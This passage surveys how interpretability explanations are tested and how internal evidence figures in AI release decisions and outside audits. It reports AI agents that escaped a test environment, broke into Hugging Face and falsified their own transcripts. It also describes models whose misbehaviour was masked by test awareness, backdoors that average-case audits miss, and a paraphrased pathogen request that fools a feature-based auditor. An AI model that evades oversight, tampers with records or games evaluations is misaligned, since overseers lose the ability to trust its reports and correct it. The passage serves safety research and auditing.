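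In the study of chest drains, agents do this kind of job by reading features from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, an agent sees a row of X-rays with the most active patches highlighted and judges whether those patches mark the disease or something else, such as a device, printed text or the patient's position. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) uses similar features to flag tumour outlines that are probably wrong. This is useful in a clinic, but it can't show whether the correct outlines rest on valid evidence.

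All of these methods work best for cues that someone can name or see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it. For such cues, testing the data can be easier than testing the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness. If a sharpness detector can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the shortcut is available to any model trained on them. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. A model trained on COVIDx may not use those cues, so it needs its own test with sharpened and blurred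 images.

### Whether explanations help people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
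|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, one point below the sound one, while people with no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations helped a little, but a neutral 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the faulty classifier. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, and people with a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty classifier.

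A more direct test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. In experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its output on seven new ones. One task used pictures of huskies and wolves chosen to give the model a bias. To control for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention, some participants saw explanations that contained no information about the model. These participants predicted the model's output less accurately than those who saw no explanation.

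Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 online workers to rate how clear and how similar the image sets for different neurons were. SemanticLens's automatic scores agreed well with the workers' ratings, with correlations above 0.74. The automatic scores were often better than the workers at picking the odd one out of three concepts, though the workers may have rushed because they were paid per task. Software can therefore do much of the sorting, but someone who knows the disease still has to judge whether a cue is medically valid.

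## Testing an explanation of a mechanism and proving bounds from it

Swapping the letters on an X-ray can show that a classifier uses them, but not how it turns them into a diagnosis. Explanations of such mechanisms usually claim that a particular circuit does a particular task. For example, researchers have described a circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 uses to supply "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the shop. Removing the circuit, or everything outside it, tests such a claim, but only on average over the inputs tried. For some small networks, researchers can also prove a bound that covers untested inputs.

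### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when the analyst neutralises everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score this as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to a contrasting prompt. $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with every component replaced, then $f = 4/5 = 0.8$.

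The score can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them does better than the full model. An analyst who only wants to find the components that help can accept a score of 1.2, but one who wants to know how the model works should treat it as an error of 0.2.

A complete circuit includes every part that can perform the task, including backups, so removing the circuit should destroy the network's ability to perform it. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts, but this can be defined in several ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates these definitions with a network that receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. Part $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, parts $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs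 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. Each circuit below also outputs $x_2$.

| Circuit | Kind of minimality | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| All six parts | Quasi-minimal | At least one part is necessary, though $v_6$ is not |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Local | No single part can go, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset | No combination of parts can go, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
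| $v_1$ | Cardinal | No smaller circuit works |

A search that removes one part at a time can stop at $v_1, v_2, v_3$, which is three times larger than necessary.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of components shows where a computation happens but not what each component contributes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests claims about both. The analyst draws the explanation as a simple diagram and matches each step to a part of the model.

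Suppose a model receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two checks with "or", while part C and the third number are irrelevant. If this is right, the analyst can run the model on (5, 6, 7) and replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, picks a random replacement that the explanation allows at each step, and makes all the replacements in the same run.

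The score compares the loss in this test with two reference points:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrambled}} - L_{\text{test}}}{L_{\text{scrambled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The scrambled loss comes from pairing the model's outputs with the labels of other inputs. If the loss is 2.0 for the full model, 6.0 when scrambled and 2.8 under the test, the explanation recovers $3.2/4.0 = 80\%$ of the performance. Low scores on this scale are inflated, because confident wrong answers give a higher loss than cautious guesses. If guessing from the overall frequency of each answer gave a loss of 4.0, a test run that had lost all information about the input could still score 50%.

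Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. In the explanation, three attention heads pass the important information to the output, and further claims describe how they obtain it. The explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance with one set of further claims, 84% with another, and 72% with both. Redwood also tested explanations of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual simple account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. A revised account, in which the heads could match three tokens instead of one and information could flow along more routes, recovered 86%.

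Scores tend to fall as explanations become more specific, because each added detail allows more replacements. An explanation that treats the whole network as relevant, without describing its parts, allows no replacements and so recovers 100%. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing explanations with a similar level of detail. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so an explanation based on the wrong one would pass the test.

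One of the method's developers later commented on the post that the results had persuaded the team to stop working on interpretability. The developer thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

### How the choice of replacement changes the score

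The 80% in the example applies to only one way of replacing activations. If setting the same components to zero raised the loss to 4.0, the explanation would recover only 50%.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. A model should output $a + 5$, where $a$ is 0 or 4 with equal probability. One component outputs $a$, the other outputs 4 or 6 at random, and the model adds the two. The model is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. If we pair its outputs with the targets of other inputs, the average squared error is 9. The explanation to test is the true claim that only the first component carries information about the answer.

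| Replacement for the second component | Squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | −200% |
| Its average, 5 | 0 | 112.5% |
| Its value on another input | 1 | 100% |

Replacing a component's value with zero removes a constant that the output needs, and replacing it with the average removes noise that the real model has. Only resampling, which uses the value from another input, keeps the component's usual range of values while breaking their connection with the input, so Redwood Research prefer it. Replacing the value with zero can also trigger a backup that hides the component's importance, while resampling may leave the backup off and reveal the damage.

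Resampling can also make an explanation look better than it is, because replacing two correlated activations independently can cancel some of the model's own noise. The task being tested also depends on which inputs supply the replacements. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the circuit ranks Mary above a name that isn't in the sentence, which is easier than ranking Mary above John.

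Seth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Their library, which also supplied the circuit-based pruning scores, therefore reports several checks instead of one number.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness of 0.8 doesn't say whether the missing 0.2 matters. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with pass-or-fail tests of three requirements:

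- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be as likely to do better than the model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** when the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit as a dummy.

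They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Supplying "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
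| Giving a war an end year after its start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better but ignores by how much. A circuit that is always trivially worse therefore fails, while one that is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half passes. A pass means only that the test found no violation, so a circuit is more likely to pass when there is little data.

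Despite the failures, Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were far from random parts of the network. Two of them could also lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model. The circuits roughly located the computation, but they were not the complete, minimal mechanisms that the word "circuit" suggests.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

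By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits, but each paper chose its own tasks and measures. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues sets common ones. Its tasks are supplying the name in sentences like the one about Mary, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Some pairings of model and task are not useful because the model can't do the task. GPT-2 Small, for example, got only 6% of the simpler multiple-choice questions right.

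The first part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and compute two areas. The area under the curve rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any difference from the model. Because the scores cover many sizes, a method can't win through a convenient choice of cut-off. Methods based on attribution and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best.

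The second part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as which option is correct. The test swaps the part of the activation that the method identifies between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as it would if only the variable had changed. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples to learn what directions to swap. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs than the comparison with distributed alignment search, because only distributed alignment search has the advantage of training on the variable in question.

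Later work has tried to recover the cooperating components that attribution misses. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, compared three methods on the GPT-2 name task. Attribution patching took 4 seconds and agreed 69.8% of the time with the circuit that researchers had mapped by hand. A slower method that learns which connections to keep took 2,921 seconds and reached 77.2%. Using attribution for a lenient first pass and the slower method for the rest took 1,579 seconds and reached 75.9%. The combination also kept a group of heads that stop GPT-2 from repeating the subject's name, which attribution alone had partly discarded. However, the hand-mapped circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests, so agreement with it is a weak standard.

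Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, looked for circuits made of features instead of heads. They reconsidered features just below the cut-off if they worked well with features already chosen. With 50 features per prompt, this raised average faithfulness on the name task in Gemma-2-2B from 0.29 to 0.34. With 200 features, faithfulness averaged 0.55 with or without this step.

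The standard deviation around that 0.55 average was 0.46. If the scores of individual prompts followed a bell curve, about 12% would be below zero, meaning the circuit did worse on those prompts than if every component had been replaced.

### Proving a bound from the mechanism

A task with four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can check them all and so prove what the model's accuracy is. Ten tokens would give more than $10^{18}$ inputs, too many to check, so a proof would need a shortcut. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives shortcuts from an understanding of how the model works.

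Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so 34 gets about 41 times as much as 31.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights gives a lower bound on the accuracy of any model of this design. The second is that calculation, carried out on one model's weights. The proof's length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

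One shortcut uses the fact that the output is a weighted mixture of what the head copies. The proof uses simplified sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. If the model is right on every simplified sequence that can be made from an input's own numbers, it must be right on the input too. There are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, combinations of three values. Because this number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Shorter proofs avoid checking every triple by treating smaller numbers as a group and assuming the worst case for them.

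| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and its bound is less than 5 points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but its bound is another 25 points lower.

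Shorter proofs give looser bounds because they examine parts of the model separately. Suppose one part adds $y$ to the right answer's lead and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. Together they have no effect. But a proof that adds the worst case for each part gets 0 from the first and −10 from the second, for a total of −10, although no single value of $y$ gives both. The refinement in the table moves the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. It would give the correct total of 0 in this example, and it doubled the bound in the real models.

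Gross and colleagues compare their method to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to the most harmful possible value, which makes the bound a strict test of an explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention matched the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations with such proofs, taking a tight bound as evidence of accuracy and a short proof as evidence of simplicity.

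### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

Every explanation leaves something out, but in an ordinary test the effects of the omitted terms mostly cancel. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each shift the right answer's lead by 0.01, up or down at random. The total shift is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses no information about how the terms are related has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead, a total shift of 1. If the lead is 0.5 before these shifts, the model is almost always right, but the proof can't guarantee that any of its answers are correct.

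This happened even in the one-layer models. The strongest pattern in the table of attention scores was about 620 times larger than the next, so a description that kept only that pattern was very accurate. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One way around this would be to accept an argument about what typically happens instead of a proof about the worst case.

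According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since extended compact proofs to transformers that do modular addition and other operations from group theory, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The paper says the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers must write each proof by hand. It suggests deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for several layers.

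Estimating a model's average accuracy doesn't require a proof. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would estimate the model's 99.92% accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A proof is worth doing if it's used to measure how good an explanation is, or to establish something that sampling can't.

### Circuits and features with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays close to the model throughout a region of inputs. For every image $z$ within a small distance of the chosen examples, they require

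$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ is the model's, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. To check this, they join the circuit and the model into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to a verifier, a program that computes what range of outputs is possible. They start from the full model and remove a part only if the verifier confirms that the condition still holds. For comparison, they ran the same search with a test on sampled images instead.

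| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second but usually produced a circuit that some tiny change to an image could break. The verified circuits all withstood such changes, as their construction guarantees, and were only slightly larger.

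A second guarantee requires the circuit to stay within the limit when the removed parts are replaced with any set of values they could take on inputs in the region. Circuits that had passed with zero or average values as replacements met this requirement in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Combining the two guarantees also helps in finding a minimal circuit. Adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ does in the XOR example. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit with both guarantees can't break them. Removing parts one at a time then always ends with a circuit from which no combination of parts can be removed without losing a guarantee.

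These are small image classifiers. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify SAEs and transcoders (which imitate an MLP using sparse features) one layer at a time. To show that a guarantee is needed, they replaced one word of GPT-2's input with a synonym, which changed more than half of an SAE's 20 strongest features in the worst layer. In their main illustration, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but a paraphrase activates features for workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would let the paraphrase through.

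For each layer, one method collects the activations from many paraphrases of a sentence, encloses them in a continuous region, and proves an upper bound on the sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s error anywhere in that region. The bounds were loose, especially in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors in later layers, so the verifier is only partly responsible for the looseness. Retraining one GPT-2 SAE with the verifier's bound as part of its objective reduced the bound by about 90%.

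Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every change in the region. The SAE may not be the cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym edits, and a faithful description of an unstable model should change too. The proofs for separate layers also don't yet combine into a proof for the whole model. Combining them would require each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and at the layer examined most closely the region was about five times too small.

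### Average faithfulness and a guarantee for every input

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail completely on the inputs that matter most to an auditor. Suppose a model trained to pick the largest of four numbers also has a backdoor that a single sequence triggers, and a proposed circuit leaves the backdoor out. The circuit matches the model on the other 16,777,215 sequences, so its average score is almost perfect. A random sample of 10,000 sequences has a 0.06% chance of including the trigger.

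A proof about average accuracy would not exclude the backdoor either. A guarantee of 95.31% allows about 787,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. To rule out the backdoor, a proof has to limit the difference between the circuit and the model on each input, and even then it covers only the inputs in its stated region. Hadad and colleagues' regions contain images almost indistinguishable from the chosen examples, so images with a visible sticker that triggers a backdoor would normally lie outside them.

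## Using the findings in a release decision or an outside audit

The person deciding whether to release a model has no proof of how it behaves on every input. They usually rely on a report by other people, and they need enough detail to judge how far to trust it. The table lists what the report should contain, with an invented example about a bank's chatbot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In English conversations about savings, the chatbot does not favour the bank's own accounts over better ones |
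| Access | Weights and activations of the version due for release, but no training data |
| Checks passed | The result held with three separately trained SAEs and with reworded questions |
| Missed problems | The same procedure missed 6 of 20 preferences that colleagues had planted in copies of the chatbot |
| What would overturn it | Swapping the names of two accounts in otherwise identical questions changes more than 5% of recommendations |

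The claim is deliberately narrow. It doesn't cover mortgages or conversations in Spanish, so a manager needs more tests before releasing the chatbot for those uses. The last item is a test that the bank's critics could run without seeing the weights. Analysts are most likely to leave out the number of missed problems, but a report of no problems is hard to interpret without it.

### What a clean result is worth

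Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 such chatbots have a hidden preference for the bank's accounts, and that the procedure never flags a sound one. If it misses 30% of the faulty chatbots, 30 of them pass along with the 900 sound ones, so 3.2% of those that pass are faulty. If it misses 85%, the figure is 8.6%, hardly better than the 10% before any test. With either procedure, the auditors of a chatbot that passed would report that they found nothing. A procedure that flagged sound chatbots as often as faulty ones would leave the figure at 10%.

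Twenty planted cases give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Six misses in 20 are consistent with a true rate of 12% to 54%, at 95% confidence, so between 1.3% and 5.7% of the chatbots that pass would be faulty. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the auditors would need to plant 299 cases and find them all. That result would still apply only to planted faults, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

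Auditors also miss whatever they don't examine. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the fourth of the Claude break-ins described earlier was found only because the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR. If incidents are equally common in all transcripts, a search that covers 80% of the transcripts and catches 90% of the incidents in them will catch 72% of all incidents.

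A second method helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbots are faulty, and two methods each pass all the sound ones and miss half of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, 25 faulty chatbots pass both methods and make up 2.7% of those that pass. If both miss the same 50, the figure is 5.3%, the same as with one method. The main reason to add internal evidence to a decision that otherwise relies on transcripts is that a model may represent something in its activations that it leaves out of its written reasoning. How often that happens has to be measured, and a tool could still miss the same cases as a person reading the transcripts.

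### A format for evidence and a test of it

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, proposes a format that lets a reviewer trace each finding to its evidence. A package is a numbered list of entries, each containing a piece of evidence, its source and a caveat, such as a warning that a feature's label is only a hypothesis. The auditor may cite an entry only if it directly supports a finding. The auditor must also record the findings, the cited entries, a confidence level and any cautions in separate fields.

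Yoo tested the format by changing only the package and keeping the task, instructions and auditor the same. The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify the important issues in 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The internal evidence came from a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, and included SAE features, logit lens readings, steering results and written guesses about what the activations meant. The auditor wrote 600 reports using ten kinds of package. In one kind, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor was not told.

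Reviewers wrote their own account of each passage before seeing any reports. They then scored the reports for four of the packages from 1 to 5. High scores are good in every column except the last.

| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
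| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and less well grounded. Adding it to the key sentences made the reports slightly more useful. However, the combined set averaged about 23 entries, compared with three for the key sentences alone, so the gain may come from the extra material.

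The most worrying result came from the swapped evidence, where 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the auditor worked out the right answer from the passage, then cited irrelevant evidence to support it. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Readers could not have detected the problem by counting citations either, because the auditor cited about ten entries per report whether or not the internal evidence was relevant.

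The auditor also took feature labels too literally. It cited 93% of the available SAE entries when they came from the right passage and 96% when they came from the wrong one. Yoo separately used activation patching to look for where in Gemma its answers about whether a rule was binding were affected. Only two layers passed the test in the main version, both at the last token, and none did when Yoo reworded the prompt. This experiment supported a much narrower understanding of policy than the labels had suggested.

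The experiment is a harsh test of internal evidence in some respects. The misuse score penalises reliance on irrelevant internal evidence, so a package with no internal evidence is almost certain to get the best score. Another model's activations are also unlikely to show what a law requires, so the low scores may not apply to audits where the question is about the model itself. Yoo's control would be useful in those audits too. If an auditor reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence after someone swaps in evidence from another model, the conclusion didn't depend on the internal evidence.

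### How much weight internal evidence carries now

Anthropic routinely uses evidence from model internals, but only as a supplement. Lindsey writes that the company runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is building such tools partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

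Internal evidence can change how a good test result is interpreted. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document its developer published about the model's tests. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% with some of these directions, but stayed between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

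Zero cases in 100 would normally suggest a true rate of at most about 3% in scenarios like these. The steering result shows that this limit depends on the model suspecting a test, so it may not apply to real use. Steering may also change other things about the model, so the result doesn't provide a better estimate. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

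Anthropic added natural language autoencoders to the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed that the model had unexpressed suspicions of being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. The internal evidence had in effect made the clean results of the other tests less reassuring.

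OpenAI's monitorability results for GPT-6 Astra and Google's results on the accidental training penalty described in its Gemini 4 Argon report both concern written reasoning. Even Google DeepMind's interpretability team is cautious about internal methods. It wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting over long periods in complex environments.

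Investigators without evidence from inside a model may have to rely on records that the model could have altered. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into ways to edit or delete these transcripts, and METR found small-scale, successful falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

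Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report, and concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read its activations. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that reading them would have helped. OpenAI says its ordinary monitoring of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

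### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of numbered claims about catastrophic harm from its models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Several later claims depend on this one, because the absence of observed serious misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that there is little of it if models can hide it. Anthropic acknowledges this in its list of limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

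*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

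A judgement based on limited capabilities becomes outdated as models improve. Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore can't simply rely on METR's agreement about an earlier one. Replacing the argument from limited capabilities would require better evidence about detection.

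### What outside auditors can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders who can only send inputs and read replies will miss too much. With weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, interpret the model's processing and fine-tune it to expose hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about training and deployment, such as data, code and the developer's own test results. The blind auditing game described earlier supports sharing this information in particular, since the only team that failed was the one without training data.

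Direct comparisons of auditing agents give weaker support for granting auditors access to a model's internals, because black-box tools often did as well as internal ones. But those agents had a limited set of tools and mostly looked for faults that researchers had planted. Auditors with access can still choose to use only black-box tools, but they need access to check a developer's claim about an activation.

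Developers have good reasons not to send a model's weights to every auditor. A competitor with a copy would get the product of very expensive training for nothing, and a criminal could retrain the copy to remove its refusals. Auditors could still have access under the developer's control, either by working on the developer's premises or by submitting an analysis that it runs on its own computers, returning only the results. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind.

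Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. The developer only has to provide the inputs, but the smaller model may not have the original's faults.

So far, outside reviewers have mostly received information about models and how companies use them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate outside human control, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) later said the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also recommended assessing a company periodically instead of examining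 one model at release.

The terms of an outside review matter as much as the reviewers' access. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Even with this limited access, they found examples missing from the public version that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the later review of automated research, METR received extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

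In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. Anthropic plans similar arrangements with several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

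In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against treating such access mainly as a way to verify companies' claims. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Otherwise the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, and can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, METR published an appendix on its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code.

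All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had its own legal powers under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

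The article doesn't name weights or activations, so an evaluator who wanted to run ablations or fit probes would have to argue that this counts as an appropriate technical means. The model also has to be available. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A developer that wants its incidents to be analyzable in this way therefore has to keep a working copy of the model and the transcripts needed to reproduce its activations.
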